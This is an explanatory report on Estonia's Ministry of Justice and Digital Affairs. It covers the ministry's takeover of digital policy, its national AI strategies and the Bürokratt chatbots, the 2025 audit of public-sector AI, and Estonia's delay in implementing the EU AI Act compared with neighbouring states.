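# Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs and the EU AI Act

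## What is the ministry, who leads it, and what does it decide about AI?

Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (Justiits- ja Digiministeerium) is the government department responsible for justice and, since 1 January 2025, digital policy. Its justice work covers support for the courts, prisons, the prosecutor's office and the quality of legislation. Digital policy includes public e-services, state information systems, cybersecurity, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. The ministry writes national AI policy, coordinates the use of AI across the public sector, and prepares the Estonian legislation that has to accompany the AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems throughout the European Union according to their risk.

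Until the end of 2024, the ministry was called the Ministry of Justice. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications (the economy ministry) was responsible for digital policy before then, including when Estonia adopted its first AI strategy in 2019.

### How digital policy reached the justice ministry

On 11 December 2024, the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed a government bill (505 SE) that renamed the Ministry of Justice the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs. The bill amended the Government of the Republic Act, which divides work among the ministries. According to the Riigikogu, 57 members voted for it and 24 against. It also moved six areas of work to the ministry: digital society policy, public e-services, digital development and cybersecurity, state information systems, central networks, and telecommunications. Four bodies moved too, including the Information System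 Authority, which looks after the state's information systems and cybersecurity.

This change moved a portfolio between two ministries without merging them. The same Act gave the economy ministry responsibility for accessibility, land use policy and spatial planning, which had belonged to the Ministry of Regional Affairs and Agriculture. It also gave the Ministry of the Interior the coordination of civil protection, and dropped a 1995 requirement that the State Secretary, the country's senior civil servant, have a law degree.

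Riigi Teataja, the official gazette, published the Act renaming the ministry on 30 December 2024, two days before it took effect. Subsection 12 of § 105.19 of the amended law was the basis for replacing the words "Ministry of Justice" in existing legislation. Riigi Teataja's *Rules for Good Legislative Practice and Legislative Drafting* (2011), a government regulation on how ministries prepare bills, includes a note recording this replacement.

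Liisa-Ly Pakosta became Minister of Justice and Digital Affairs on 23 July 2024, when Prime Minister Kristen Michal's cabinet took office. For about five months, she headed what was still the Ministry of Justice, while the digital functions legally belonged to the economy ministry. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *A Strong Digital State Ensures Independence and Democracy* (2024), a news item of 20 November, already uses her new title. A document from the second half of 2024 that uses the title therefore does not show that the transfer had already happened.

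The Riigikogu's account of the sitting gives no reason for moving digital policy to the justice ministry. Party politics probably explains much of the move. Before July 2024, the digital portfolio belonged to Tiit Riisalo of the Estonia 200 party, who was minister of economic affairs and information technology. In Michal's cabinet, Erkki Keldo of the Reform Party took the economy portfolio, while Pakosta, also of Estonia 200, took justice and digital affairs. Estonia 200 therefore kept the digital portfolio even though it moved to a different ministry. This explanation is an inference from who received which post, and the government may have had administrative reasons as well.

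Criticism of the digital transfer is also hard to identify. Urmas Reinsalu of Isamaa, Madis Kallas of the Social Democrats and Anastassia Kovalenko-Kõlvart of the Centre Party spoke in the debate, but the Riigikogu's account does not record their arguments. The 24 votes against are weak evidence of opposition to the transfer in particular, because members were voting on the whole package, which also covered civil protection and the State Secretary.

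### The minister and her officials

Pakosta trained as a historian. She sat in the Riigikogu from 2009 to 2015 as a member of Isamaa, a conservative party, and then spent seven years as commissioner for gender equality and equal treatment. That office deals with discrimination, one of the main risks the AI Act is meant to address. She headed the National Heritage Board for a few months in 2022, then joined Estonia 200. The Estonian Government still listed her as minister in mid-November 2026.

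In April 2025 Pakosta met Inga Bērziņa, Latvia's minister for smart administration, to discuss AI, data security and deepfakes. The Baltic Times' *Estonian, Latvian ministers discuss development of AI, cyber threats* (2025) quotes her as asking for simple solutions in applying the AI Act "so that our small businesses, too, can be competitive". She also wanted guaranteed access to regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test AI systems under supervision before putting them on the market. At the Tallinn Digital Summit the previous November, she had called for public bodies and companies to develop digital services together, arguing that only such cooperation produces the best solutions. These press-release remarks are not very specific, but they suggest that Pakosta takes the AI Act as given and concentrates on what compliance will cost small firms.

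The secretary general (kantsler), the ministry's top civil servant, ranks below the minister and above the deputies who run the departments. The deputy secretary general for the digital state is responsible for AI. The Estonian Government Office's *Konkursiteade* (2025), a notice of open competition for that post, lists the duties: running and renewing the digital state, finding a new funding model for public-sector IT, introducing data-based management, and making Estonia one of the world's leading users of AI and the data economy. Another Government Office notice for the same post set an application deadline of 9 April 2025. Applicants had to include an essay of at most one page on three developments that Estonia's digital state needed in the current geopolitical situation, with concrete performance indicators.

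Tõnu Grünberg is the ministry's deputy secretary general for digital infrastructure and cybersecurity. Grünberg's *The ministry's perspective*, which looks back on 2025 and ahead to 2026, calls 2025 a turning point for Estonian cybersecurity and describes a set of basic security measures for small organisations as one of the year's most significant steps. The ministry removed the data protection law unit from its digital state department on 1 October 2025.

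Ott Velsberg, the official people abroad most associate with Estonian AI policy, led the government's work on data and AI as its chief data officer but had left by 2026. The Creative Bureaucracy Festival's *Ott Velsberg* (2026) lists him as "ex Government Chief Data Officer", now with a company called Otek OÜ, although the biography underneath still describes him as holding the office. ITAPA's *Ott Velsberg*, a Slovak conference organiser's speaker profile, lists him as global lead on data at the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation. It credits his tenure with increasing the number of government AI solutions from a few to more than 180 and with launching Bürokratt, the state's network of AI assistants. Speaker profiles are written to flatter, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a solution. Neither page names a successor.

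### Who decides what

The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs describes its AI work most exactly in *Digiriigi osakona põhimäärus* (2025), the statutes of its digital state department. The version that applied from 17 November 2025 divides the department into five units, three of which are relevant to AI.

The AI and data unit leads the ministry's work on AI. It draws up national strategies, action plans, guidelines and methods for AI and data management, monitors whether they work, and starts new projects. It is responsible for language technology, open data, and what the statutes call trustworthy and human-centred AI. It also organises shared data services for other public bodies and advises them. The IT law unit drafts legislation, including the laws that put EU rules into effect, prepares Estonia's positions on EU questions in its field, and comments on bills that other ministries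 send for approval. The digital state policy and development unit handles the broader digital strategy and runs a training programme called the Digital State Academy.

Nothing in these lists allows the department to inspect a company's AI system or fine its maker. The ministry makes policy and drafts law; checking particular systems is work for agencies. It does have a good number of those:

| Body | Main work | Ministry before 2025 |
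|---|---|---|
| Information System Authority | State information systems, cybersecurity | Economy |
| Information and Communication Technology Centre | Central IT services for government | Economy |
| State Infocommunication Foundation | Communication networks for the state | Economy |
| Estonian Internet Foundation | The .ee internet domain | Economy |
| Centre of Registers and Information Systems | State registers and their software | Justice |
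| Data Protection Inspectorate | Supervision of personal data use | Justice |

Two departments in the ministry supervise the Information System Authority. The digital state department oversees the authority's work on the state information system. The digital infrastructure and cybersecurity department oversees the rest of its work, under separate statutes from the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2025).

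The most delicate case is the Data Protection Inspectorate, which already belonged to the justice ministry's area before the reform. The inspectorate supervises the processing of personal data, which most AI systems that public bodies use on citizens involve. Its parent ministry is now also responsible for spreading AI through those same public bodies. EU data protection law requires the inspectorate to make its decisions independently, which limits how far a minister can use this position to influence it. The arrangement also has a practical advantage, because the lawyers who draft the rules and the officials who build the systems now work for one minister. But disagreements between promoters and supervisors that two ministers would once have had to settle in cabinet can now be settled within one ministry, where outsiders are less likely to hear of them.

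The economy ministry kept business policy, including the grants that help companies adopt AI. Liina Vahtras was its minister for economy and industry in November 2026. A firm in Tallinn that wants public money to introduce an AI system therefore deals with the economy ministry's policy, while the legal duties that come with the system fall under the policy of the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs.

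The division of work with the foreign ministry is less clear. The foreign ministry handles the diplomacy of global AI governance. But under the digital state department's statutes, the AI and data unit organises international cooperation on AI and represents Estonia in EU and other international bodies, and the policy unit prepares and presents Estonian positions on digital policy in the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In practice, the AI specialists work in the justice ministry, regardless of who leads the delegation.

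Prime Minister Michal has also set up an advisory board called Eesti.ai. At its second meeting, on 17 June 2026, the board agreed that Estonia should create "AI ID codes", according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). These codes would let an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, act for a person or company within defined limits and in a way that others can check. Michal backed the proposal. The board cannot legislate, but with the prime minister's support it can set the ministry's agenda.

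### The AI Act, and why it needs Estonian law

Much of that agenda comes from the EU. The EU's AI law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*.

At the top are uses that the Act prohibits altogether. There are nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
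- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public spaces
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The digital omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package to simplify EU digital law, added a ninth, which is aimed at "nudification" apps among others and applies from December 2026.

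High-risk AI systems are legal but must meet the Act's strictest requirements. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and AI safety components in transport networks or surgical robots. The third level, limited risk, mostly brings transparency duties, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine. Most AI falls into the remaining level, minimal risk, and gets no new duties under this scheme.

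The AI Act is an EU regulation, so unlike a directive it applies directly. An Estonian company that sells a banned AI system breaks the law even if the Riigikogu has passed no law on the matter. But Estonia has to appoint the officials who detect violations. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and enforces the Act, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify those systems. It must also set its own rules on penalties. Estonia has been slow to meet these requirements.

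The minister also cannot settle it alone by decree. Under the drafting rules in Riigi Teataja, a bill may not delegate to a minister's regulation any subject that the Constitution reserves for an Act of parliament, such as restrictions on fundamental rights, liability, and out-of-court proceedings. Powers to search a company's records or to fine it fall within that list. Finland faced a similar task. Its bill of 8 May 2025, described in the Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Government submits to Parliament legislation to implement the first phase of EU* (2025), proposed a new act on the supervision of certain AI systems, with provisions on the competent authorities, and changes to existing acts on product surveillance and on the enforcement of fines.

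Before drafting an Estonian bill of this kind, a ministry normally writes a legislative intent document (väljatöötamiskavatsus, or VTK) that sets out the problem, compares possible solutions, describes how similar countries have handled it and estimates the effects. Riigi Teataja lists an exception for bills that implement EU law, if officials already did the equivalent analysis while the EU law was still a draft.

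Since 25 May 2025, the rules have also required any bill that adds to the administrative burden on companies, people or non-governmental organisations to include changes that reduce it. This condition fits Pakosta's concern for small firms. The government can waive it for taxes and similar public payments, treaties, temporary requirements, and essential defence or security needs. Its importance for AI is debatable, because most of the paperwork for a high-risk system comes from the AI Act itself, which an Estonian bill cannot reduce. The condition would apply to any administrative burden Estonia chose to add.

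## What have Estonia's AI strategies and Bürokratt produced?

Estonia has adopted three national AI plans since 2019, each with a bigger budget than the last. The economy ministry led all three, but the justice ministry inherited the third partway through, when it took over digital policy. By the government's own count, the first two plans met most of their main targets for the public sector. But officials listed a project once an agency had carried it out, and it could stay on the list long after the agency had stopped using the result.

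### Pilots first: 2019 to 2021

In 2018 the economy ministry and the Government Office brought together officials, companies and universities to work out how Estonia should adopt AI. Siim Sikkut, the economy ministry's deputy secretary general for IT and telecoms, chaired the group, which reported in May 2019. Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) mainly advised the state to start test projects quickly, in as many fields as possible, and to write a long-term strategy only after learning from them. The group opposed choosing a few priority fields because it thought this would hold back the others. That was reasonable when nobody could predict the best uses of AI, but it also made it likely that the state would end up with many small projects.

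Most of the other proposals for the public sector concerned basic skills and data. Managers often did not know what AI could do for their agency, and officials did not know how to procure it. The group therefore wanted a chief data officer in every ministry, training, checks on the quality of agencies' data, and funding that allowed for experiments. It also wanted the state to commission components, such as speech recognition, that different agencies could reuse.

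The group's economic argument was that Estonia's working-age population is shrinking, so the country needs to get more done with fewer workers. It left job losses and retraining out of its plan because it saw the problem as a lack of workers, and other ministries were already dealing with retraining.

The group had introduced the word "kratt" for a practical AI application that performs a specific function, after a folklore creature that can harm people if left unattended. It concluded that Estonia did not need a separate "kratt act" because existing law would be sufficient with some additions, mainly on who is liable for what a kratt does. The Ministry of Justice returned to the question in 2020 with a legislative intent document on algorithmic systems.

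Estonian public bodies had only a few AI solutions in use or in testing in 2018. By May 2019, they had 16. The agricultural registers board used one to detect whether farmers had mown the meadows for which they received support. The police used another to predict where highway patrols were needed. None of the systems made decisions by itself.

The cabinet adopted the resulting plan, *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (2019), on 25 July 2019. In it, the government promised at least €10 million over three years, counting only money it already had. The plan is mostly a table of actions, each with a responsible agency and a deadline. Some are small, such as an online course to teach the public about AI, with a budget of up to €300,000. Others fund research, including an €805,260 project on AI-based decision support in state institutions.

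Velsberg (2022), then chief data officer, reported in conference slides on the results that there were more than 80 AI uses against a target of 50, in more than 40 organisations against a target of 25. Agencies could choose from more than 20 reusable components, against a target of five. He also reported that no processes were fully automated.

*Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, found that public debate in Estonia in these years focused mainly on the technology's benefits.

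### Larger budgets, similar aims: 2022 to 2026

The expert group had wanted a long-term strategy in 2021, but Estonia adopted another short plan, for 2022 and 2023. According to Digital Watch's summary of the plan, *Estonia's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Kratt Strategy) for 2022–2023*, the government set aside at least €20 million for it and a further €100 million for general digitisation, some of which could go to AI. The plan focused more on data than before, with a target of 1,800 open datasets, up from 709. It also included the launch of Bürokratt and an amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act to permit automated decisions.

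The long-term document was the data and AI white paper for 2024–2030, which put both fields into one framework and left the details to separate action plans. Statistics Estonia (Statistikaamet), the national statistics office, welcomed the combination but criticised the draft. It said the text was more or less an explanatory note to the attached action plans, and should instead have set out the field's bottlenecks convincingly and used them to decide the future direction. The office also wanted the economy ministry to involve more of the organisations concerned.

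*Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026*, the current AI plan, belongs to this white paper. The economy ministry wrote it with the justice and education ministries, and it raises the budget to at least €85 million. National auditors later gave the figure as €60 million. The difference may come from which activities each counted, but on either figure Estonia planned to spend far more per year than before.

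| Plan | Stated budget | Main public-sector targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | At least €10m | 50 uses, 25 bodies, 5 components | 80+ uses, 40+ bodies, 20+ components |
| 2022–2023 | At least €20m | 130 solutions, 60 bodies, 40 components | 130 projects, 60 bodies, 60+ components |
| 2024–2026 | At least €85m | 300 solutions, 85 bodies | Due on 31 December 2026 |

The 2023 result is uncertain. In mid-2023, Velsberg (2023) gave the number of organisations as "40+", the same as a year earlier. The economy ministry later put it at 60 for the end of the year, matching the target, but at more than 65 elsewhere in the same document. It also described the 130 as projects that agencies had carried out, then a page later used 130 as the baseline for solutions that agencies had put into use. These measures differ because a failed pilot counts as a project carried out but not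 as a solution put into use.

Estonia would have to more than double its total in three years to reach 300 solutions by the end of 2026. The only later figure, from Velsberg's speaker profile, is "more than 180".

The economy ministry acknowledged several weaknesses. Agencies did not know what other agencies were doing and duplicated their work. They built what was easy to build, even where it had little effect. Staff worked on AI projects on top of their normal duties, which cut into their nights. The reusable components became outdated quickly, and only a few were easy to reuse.

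The plan's remedies include €12 million for AI projects in public bodies, €9.8 million for a competence centre to help them, and €9.7 million for at least 70 organisations to write and carry out their own AI plans. Every ministry was to name a person responsible for AI by the end of 2025. The target is for 26% of companies to use AI by 2026 and 75% by 2030, up from 5.2% in 2023.

### Bürokratt, from one assistant to many chatbots

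Bürokratt, a pun on the Estonian for "bureaucrat", began as an idea in the 2019 expert group's report. People would deal with the whole state through one virtual assistant, without needing to know which agency handled what. The government scheduled a concept for December 2019 and a pilot for September 2020.

ComplexDiscovery's *Extract from Artificial Intelligence for Estonia* reproduces part of a 2020 paper that describes Bürokratt as a network of public and private AI applications that would look to the user like a single channel. People would be able to reach it from any device and through any widely used virtual assistant, including commercial ones. The economy ministry was still presenting it as a vision of how public services should work, by text and by voice, in IRCAI's *Bürokratt* (2022), an entry in an international collection of AI projects.

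Agencies received shared chatbot software developed by the Information System Authority. Each agency puts its own copy, usually hosted on the government cloud, on its website or in its app. The agency also has to train its copy, and the quality of the answers depends heavily on how much work its staff put into this. Bürokratt handles simple questions and staff take the harder ones, according to the slides *Tehisintellekti ajastu uue toostusrevolutsiooni tulek* (2023).

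The original vision depends on handling questions meant for another agency, which is the difficult case. Under the 2024–2026 plan, the Information System Authority was first to build an application that handles enquiries automatically within one agency, with at least 90% accuracy, by mid-2024. A second application, with the same accuracy, was to do this between agencies by the end of 2024, so that the various Bürokratts could communicate with each other. At 90% accuracy, one enquiry in ten would still go wrong, which is tolerable if a person catches the mistake but much less so if someone misses a deadline because of it.

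At the end of 2023, the economy ministry noted that agencies were keen on Bürokratt, but that a year of rapid progress in generative AI had greatly raised their expectations of it. The plan therefore called for connecting a general-purpose GPT model by mid-2024 and adding an anonymiser, which removes personal details from text, in early 2025. On this timetable, the model would be available about nine months before the anonymiser could protect the data that people might type into it.

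Take-up has been slow. At the end of 2023, eight organisations used Bürokratt and six services were connected to it. The plan's targets for the end of 2026 are 100 institutions and 180 services, with a budget of €5.8 million. The target of 100 institutions is odd because, under the same plan, only 85 public institutions are expected to be using AI of any kind by then. Officials may have counted institutions differently in the two cases, but it seems more likely that nobody compared the numbers.

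The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) reports that ten organisations used Bürokratt, including the Tax and Customs Board and the Police and Border Guard Board. The state had spent more than €6 million on developing it, or over €600,000 per organisation. Most of the cost of software comes before anyone uses it, so this average would fall quickly if dozens more organisations joined. The number of organisations also shows little about how many people get a useful answer, which would be a better test of the programme.

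The ministry itself has since criticised Bürokratt, giving it a yellow mark when it rated AI applications in November 2026. Silver Traat, who heads AI and innovation at the Information System Authority, replied that yellow did not mean the system was unsafe or banned, according to Äripäev's *Ministeerium* (2026).

### What the auditors found in 2025

The National Audit Office published its overview on 30 May 2025, as part of a joint project with audit offices in other European countries. Its auditors read the strategies, interviewed officials, including Velsberg, and sent a questionnaire to 58 public organisations, 48 of which replied. They finished this work in December 2024, so the findings describe the situation the present ministry inherited.

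The ministry's public list on kratid.ee had more than 130 AI solutions from 53 organisations. Nobody had updated it for two or three years, and it included solutions that agencies had abandoned. Of the 48 organisations that answered the survey, 20 had created AI solutions. Fewer than 30 of these solutions were in active use. Most were still in testing, and the auditors saw no significant savings, better services or faster decisions from them.

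The two numbers cover different organisations, so the difference between them does not mean that about 100 of the 130 solutions had disappeared. The 48 organisations that replied to the survey include no municipalities, hospitals or universities, while health is the largest category on the ministry's list, with 27 entries. The survey probably missed some working systems. The comparison still shows that the official total was a poor guide to what the state was using.

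The auditors also reported that several specialists doubted whether many of the listed solutions were AI, mainly because they could not learn. This criticism depends on a strict definition. The National Audit Office treats the capacity to learn as a key feature of AI and regards a system with fixed inputs and outputs as mere automation. Under the AI Act, an AI system "may" adapt after it goes into use but does not have to. A model that a developer trains once and leaves unchanged could therefore fail the auditors' test and still fall under the Act.

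Some of the systems in use sound worthwhile. The Tax and Customs Board uses one model to look for VAT refund fraud and another to look for contraband in X-ray images. The Riigikogu uses speech recognition to transcribe its sittings. The Environment Agency identifies animals in trail-camera pictures to estimate their numbers. These are narrow tools for people who know exactly what they need, and they have little in common with the single assistant envisioned for Bürokratt.

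Foreign products had meanwhile spread without much planning. Of the 48 organisations, 35 were using ChatGPT or had used it, making it far more common than Bürokratt. Altogether, 41 used ready-made foreign AI tools, and 33 organisations had no internal rules for using them. The auditors knew of no major security incident involving AI, but they warned that staff without such rules could leak data.

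They asked the 20 organisations that had built AI solutions what stood in the way:

| Obstacle | Share of the 20 organisations |
|---|---|
| Data quality | 80% |
| Funding and costs | 65% |
| Lack of technical knowledge | 60% |
| Access to data | 50% |
| Legal restrictions | 50% |
| Data security risks | 45% |

Data quality was a problem well beyond this group. Of all 48 organisations, 38 rated their own data as only satisfactory or poor, and a third did nothing to assess or improve it. In the health information system, for example, doctors enter much of the patient data as free text, which computers cannot easily analyse until people agree on common terms and formats.

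Data protection law hinders AI projects partly because it restricts the use of personal data, both for training a model and for running it. A health care provider, for instance, may use a patient's data only once treatment has begun, such as with a doctor's appointment. The auditors also found that organisations did not know the rules well enough and tended to give up on projects when unsure. Guidance can solve this second problem without a change in the law.

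Money was a problem mainly after launch. EU grants paid for most new solutions but usually could not cover maintenance, so an agency could build a system and then be unable to keep it running. Among organisations that had built AI solutions, 95% named a lighter staff workload as a benefit, but only 45% named cost savings. In principle, the time saved should eventually pay for maintenance, but only if the agency turns it into money or other work. Most had not planned that far, as 37 of the 48 organisations had no strategy or action plan for AI.

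The government had made planning harder by not reporting on its results. In 2019 it promised a yearly overview of the strategy's progress, and in the 2024–2026 plan it promises to inform the public at least once a year. According to the National Audit Office, the economy ministry had not prepared any report on the implementation of the AI strategies. A roadmap for shared computing infrastructure, due in September 2023, had been delayed by a year and still did not exist.

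### What the ministry was asked to change

The auditors wanted the ministry to concentrate on removing obstacles, in particular by helping public bodies make the right legal choices through guidance, training and advice. They also wanted a regularly updated list of AI solutions, so that agencies could learn from each other and avoid building the same thing twice. They asked agencies to improve their data and to check whether a solution would be worth its cost before starting work on it.

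The ministry was already revising the list when the auditors wrote. *Krattide kasutuslood* ("kratt use cases"), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, gives newer examples. Hankelooja drafts procurement documents from past tenders. The Riigikogu has an assistant that searches legislative material and answers questions about bills. OTT2, at the Unemployment Insurance Fund, estimates each jobseeker's prospects so that counsellors can concentrate on those most likely to stay unemployed.

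The entry lists a forecast accuracy above 98% for OTT2. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what the system forecasts and how common the outcome is. For example, if only two in a hundred jobseekers became long-term unemployed, a system that never predicted long-term unemployment would also be right 98% of the time.

The state offers grants and practical help to agencies that want to build AI systems. The 2024–2026 plan includes €12 million for AI projects themselves, a small part of the whole budget. The AI support portfolio provides workshops, consulting and a data sandbox, where agencies can test ideas on data before committing to a project. Estonia also promotes privacy-enhancing technologies, which reduce the amount of personal data an analysis needs, and a data competence centre advises agencies on using them. This help is well suited to the obstacles the auditors found,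 especially the legal ones, but much of it was in place or planned before their overview appeared, so it is unclear how much the ministry changed in response. None of it pays for long-term maintenance.

ITL, the association of Estonian IT and telecommunications companies, asked the state to move faster in a position paper published on 20 March 2026. ITL (2026) wants the state to follow an "AI-first" principle, under which public bodies would assess whether AI could do the work before they begin to develop or digitise any process. It also wants tenders to describe the result an agency needs and leave the technical details to the bidders. Pilots should lead to permanent use across the public sector, it argues, and the state's productivity should grow without additional staff.

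The companies agree with the auditors on several points. Both consider data quality a precondition, and ITL wants public data to be machine-readable by default. ITL also wants to measure success by productivity and added value, and explicitly rejects the number of projects, the measure the government had used since 2019. It asks for guidance, self-assessment tools and test environments to make Estonia one of the easiest countries in Europe in which to comply with the AI Act.

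The two differ on how readily an agency should choose AI. Some organisations told the auditors that they had dropped planned projects because the models were too imprecise or because ordinary automation was cheaper. An honest AI-first assessment would reach the same conclusion in such cases, but ITL's members sell these systems and would gain from a state that favours buying them. The association wants the state to be a first customer for the same reason, since those orders help companies export later. The proposal may still be right, because a government that has paid for pilots for seven years needs a way to turn the good ones into ordinary services.

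ITL also asked for a permanent body in which the state, researchers and companies would set priorities together. The prime minister's Eesti.ai board now does some of this work. Luukas Ilves, the government's former chief information officer, took charge of public-sector AI adoption at Eesti.ai in October 2026, according to Деловые ведомости's *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026). He started three months before the current AI plan expires.

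## How far has Estonia put the AI Act into effect, and what changes did it seek?

By mid-June 2026, Estonia had listed the public bodies that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, but it had not named the authorities that enforce the Act, more than ten months after the deadline. It put more visible effort into changing the law. On 12 February 2026, the government approved the ministry's detailed positions on the digital omnibus. Estonia got roughly what it asked for on the most urgent point, a later start for the high-risk rules.

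### What a member state has to do

Each government had to meet the first deadline by publishing its list of fundamental rights bodies by 2 November 2024. These bodies may ask for the documents the Act requires for high-risk AI systems if they need them for their work. By 2 August 2025, governments also had to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities, choose a single contact point, report on the authorities' money and staff, and send the Commission their rules on penalties. The Act originally gave governments until 2 August 2026 to have a regulatory sandbox running.

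The market surveillance authority does most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's online guide *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, it can monitor AI systems remotely, inspect a provider's documents, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. The notifying authority has a narrower job because most high-risk systems do not need outside certification. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries apply the Act, says this certification applies to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need it under other EU laws.

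Governments can choose one central authority or many, within limits. By default, the authority that already checks a regulated product also oversees the AI in it. For sensitive uses such as policing, governments must choose the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence, so Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate is likely to get some role. Every authority must also be impartial. The Information System Authority would therefore be an awkward candidate, because it develops the Bürokratt software and could end up checking its own product.

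Penalties are probably the hardest part to draft. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for using a banned system. But according to the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, Estonia's legal system does not allow administrative fines of the usual EU kind, so the inspectorate imposes GDPR fines through misdemeanour proceedings. If Estonia does the same for AI, the implementing act has to define the offences and specify who conducts the proceedings, which takes more work than adding a task to an agency's statutes.

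### Estonia's record since 2025

Five weeks before the August deadline, Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department, sent every member state a courtesy reminder, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Governments that had not yet passed a law were to describe the steps taken, the steps remaining, the expected date of adoption and anything in domestic politics that might affect it. The ministry's document register lists Velsberg as the official responsible for the letter.

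Like Estonia, many other member states fell behind schedule. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the appointments, found that most member states were behind one week before the deadline.

On 17 February 2026, the Data Protection Inspectorate, also called the Estonian Data Protection Authority in English, answered questions from a Polish data protection website. Its *Answer to request* (2026) confirmed that Estonia had no specific national legislation on AI in force and had not yet enacted an implementing act.

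Four months later, on 17 June, the Future of Life Institute counted nine member states that had named both kinds of authority and twelve that had partly done so. Estonia was among the remaining six, with Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Greece. Austria had a service desk that might become its authority, and Belgium's coalition agreement pointed to a likely regulator. For Estonia, the institute's tracker lists only three fundamental rights bodies and the economy ministry's attendance at a meeting of the EU's AI Board in September 2024, before that ministry lost the portfolio. This is good evidence that Estonia had not publicly named an authority by June, but weak evidence about any drafting inside the justice ministry.

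*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a mapping dated 1 September, puts Estonia among the countries with a centralised model, where one main body oversees AI. This does not establish that Estonia has appointed any authority. The article does not name the Estonian body, and it puts Austria and Belgium in the same group, although neither had appointed its authorities by June. The label may therefore describe a planned arrangement.

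The government has moved faster on other AI legislation. On 12 November 2026 the cabinet approved a bill that would let people register a code for software acting on their behalf, according to Teige in *Estonia's Code for AI*. The prime minister's Eesti.ai board had backed the idea only five months earlier. The bill amends the Public Information Act and is separate from the AI Act's implementing act. Vahtras, the economy minister, presented the bill, although digital policy belongs to Pakosta's ministry. A register of codes is easier to legislate for than a system of inspections and fines, but the difference in speed suggests that political priority explains part of the implementing act's delay.

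Estonia has been late with similar tasks before. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required each country to name a coordinator by 17 February 2024. *European Commission sends letter of formal notice to six member states* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that the Commission opened infringement proceedings on 24 April that year, and that Estonia was one of three countries that had not named a coordinator. Agence Europe lists Estonia among 18 countries that received similar letters over the Data Governance Act, which covers data sharing.

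The Commission could use the same procedure for the AI Act, but it would be in a weaker position to object because it spent much of the year after the deadline trying to postpone other parts of the law.

### How Finland and Lithuania did it

Finland spread the work across existing regulators, including its energy and medicines authorities. The government bill behind the law, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle EU:n tekoälyasetusta täydentäväksi lainsäädännöksi*, made the transport and communications agency, Traficom, the contact point and gave the authorities power to penalise breaches. Even Finland's law took effect five months late, on 1 January 2026.

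Lithuania chose a simpler structure, with its Communications Regulatory Authority responsible for market surveillance and its Innovation Agency as notifying authority. The Future of Life Institute already counted Lithuania as finished in June 2026. But the government's draft law on handling complaints and investigations, *Lietuvos Respublikos įstatymas dėl Europos Sąjungos dirbtinio intelekto akto įgyvendinimo* (2026), was still going through parliament that autumn. Members backed it after a debate on 15 October, according to ELTA's *Numatoma sukurti dirbtinio intelekto sistemos teisinį reguliavimą* (2026). The law took effect on 1 December, as 15min's *Nuo gruodžio* reports.

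Slovakia and the Czech Republic were still working on their laws. Slovakia's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Teraz.sk's *Vláda* (2026). The Czech cabinet was about to discuss its bill in November 2026. The industry ministry estimates that the bill will cost more than 207 million crowns by 2028 and require at least 24 new posts at the telecoms regulator, according to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026).

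| Country | Who checks AI systems | State of the national law |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Several existing regulators | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Lithuania | Communications regulator | In force since 1 December 2026 |
| Slovakia | Investment ministry to coordinate | Planned for 1 January 2027 |
| Czech Republic | Telecoms regulator, under the bill | Before the cabinet in November 2026 |
| Estonia | Nobody named by 17 June 2026 | Not enacted by 17 February 2026 |

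Estonia has about an eighth of the Czech Republic's population, but its authorities would have to understand the same range of systems, from recruitment software to medical devices. Lithuania's model would concentrate scarce AI specialists in one place, while Finland's would require more coordination but use people who already know the products.

### What the gap means in practice

The AI Act's first bans already apply to companies in Estonia. Its duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, have also applied there since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office supervises those models centrally, so Estonia's delay has little effect on them.

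The delay matters more for a local breach. Suppose an employer in Tartu uses software to read the emotions of its call-centre staff, which the Act prohibits in most cases. Without an implementing act, no Estonian authority can use the Act to inspect the software or fine the employer. The Data Protection Inspectorate could still investigate, because the software processes personal data, but it would have to apply the GDPR's tests and penalties. The employees could also go to court. These remedies are real, but the staff would have to work out how to use other laws, even though the Commission considers individual complaints essential to enforcing the Act.

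The three fundamental rights bodies cannot fill this gap. Their special power under the Act is to access documents about high-risk systems, but providers do not yet have to produce most of those documents.

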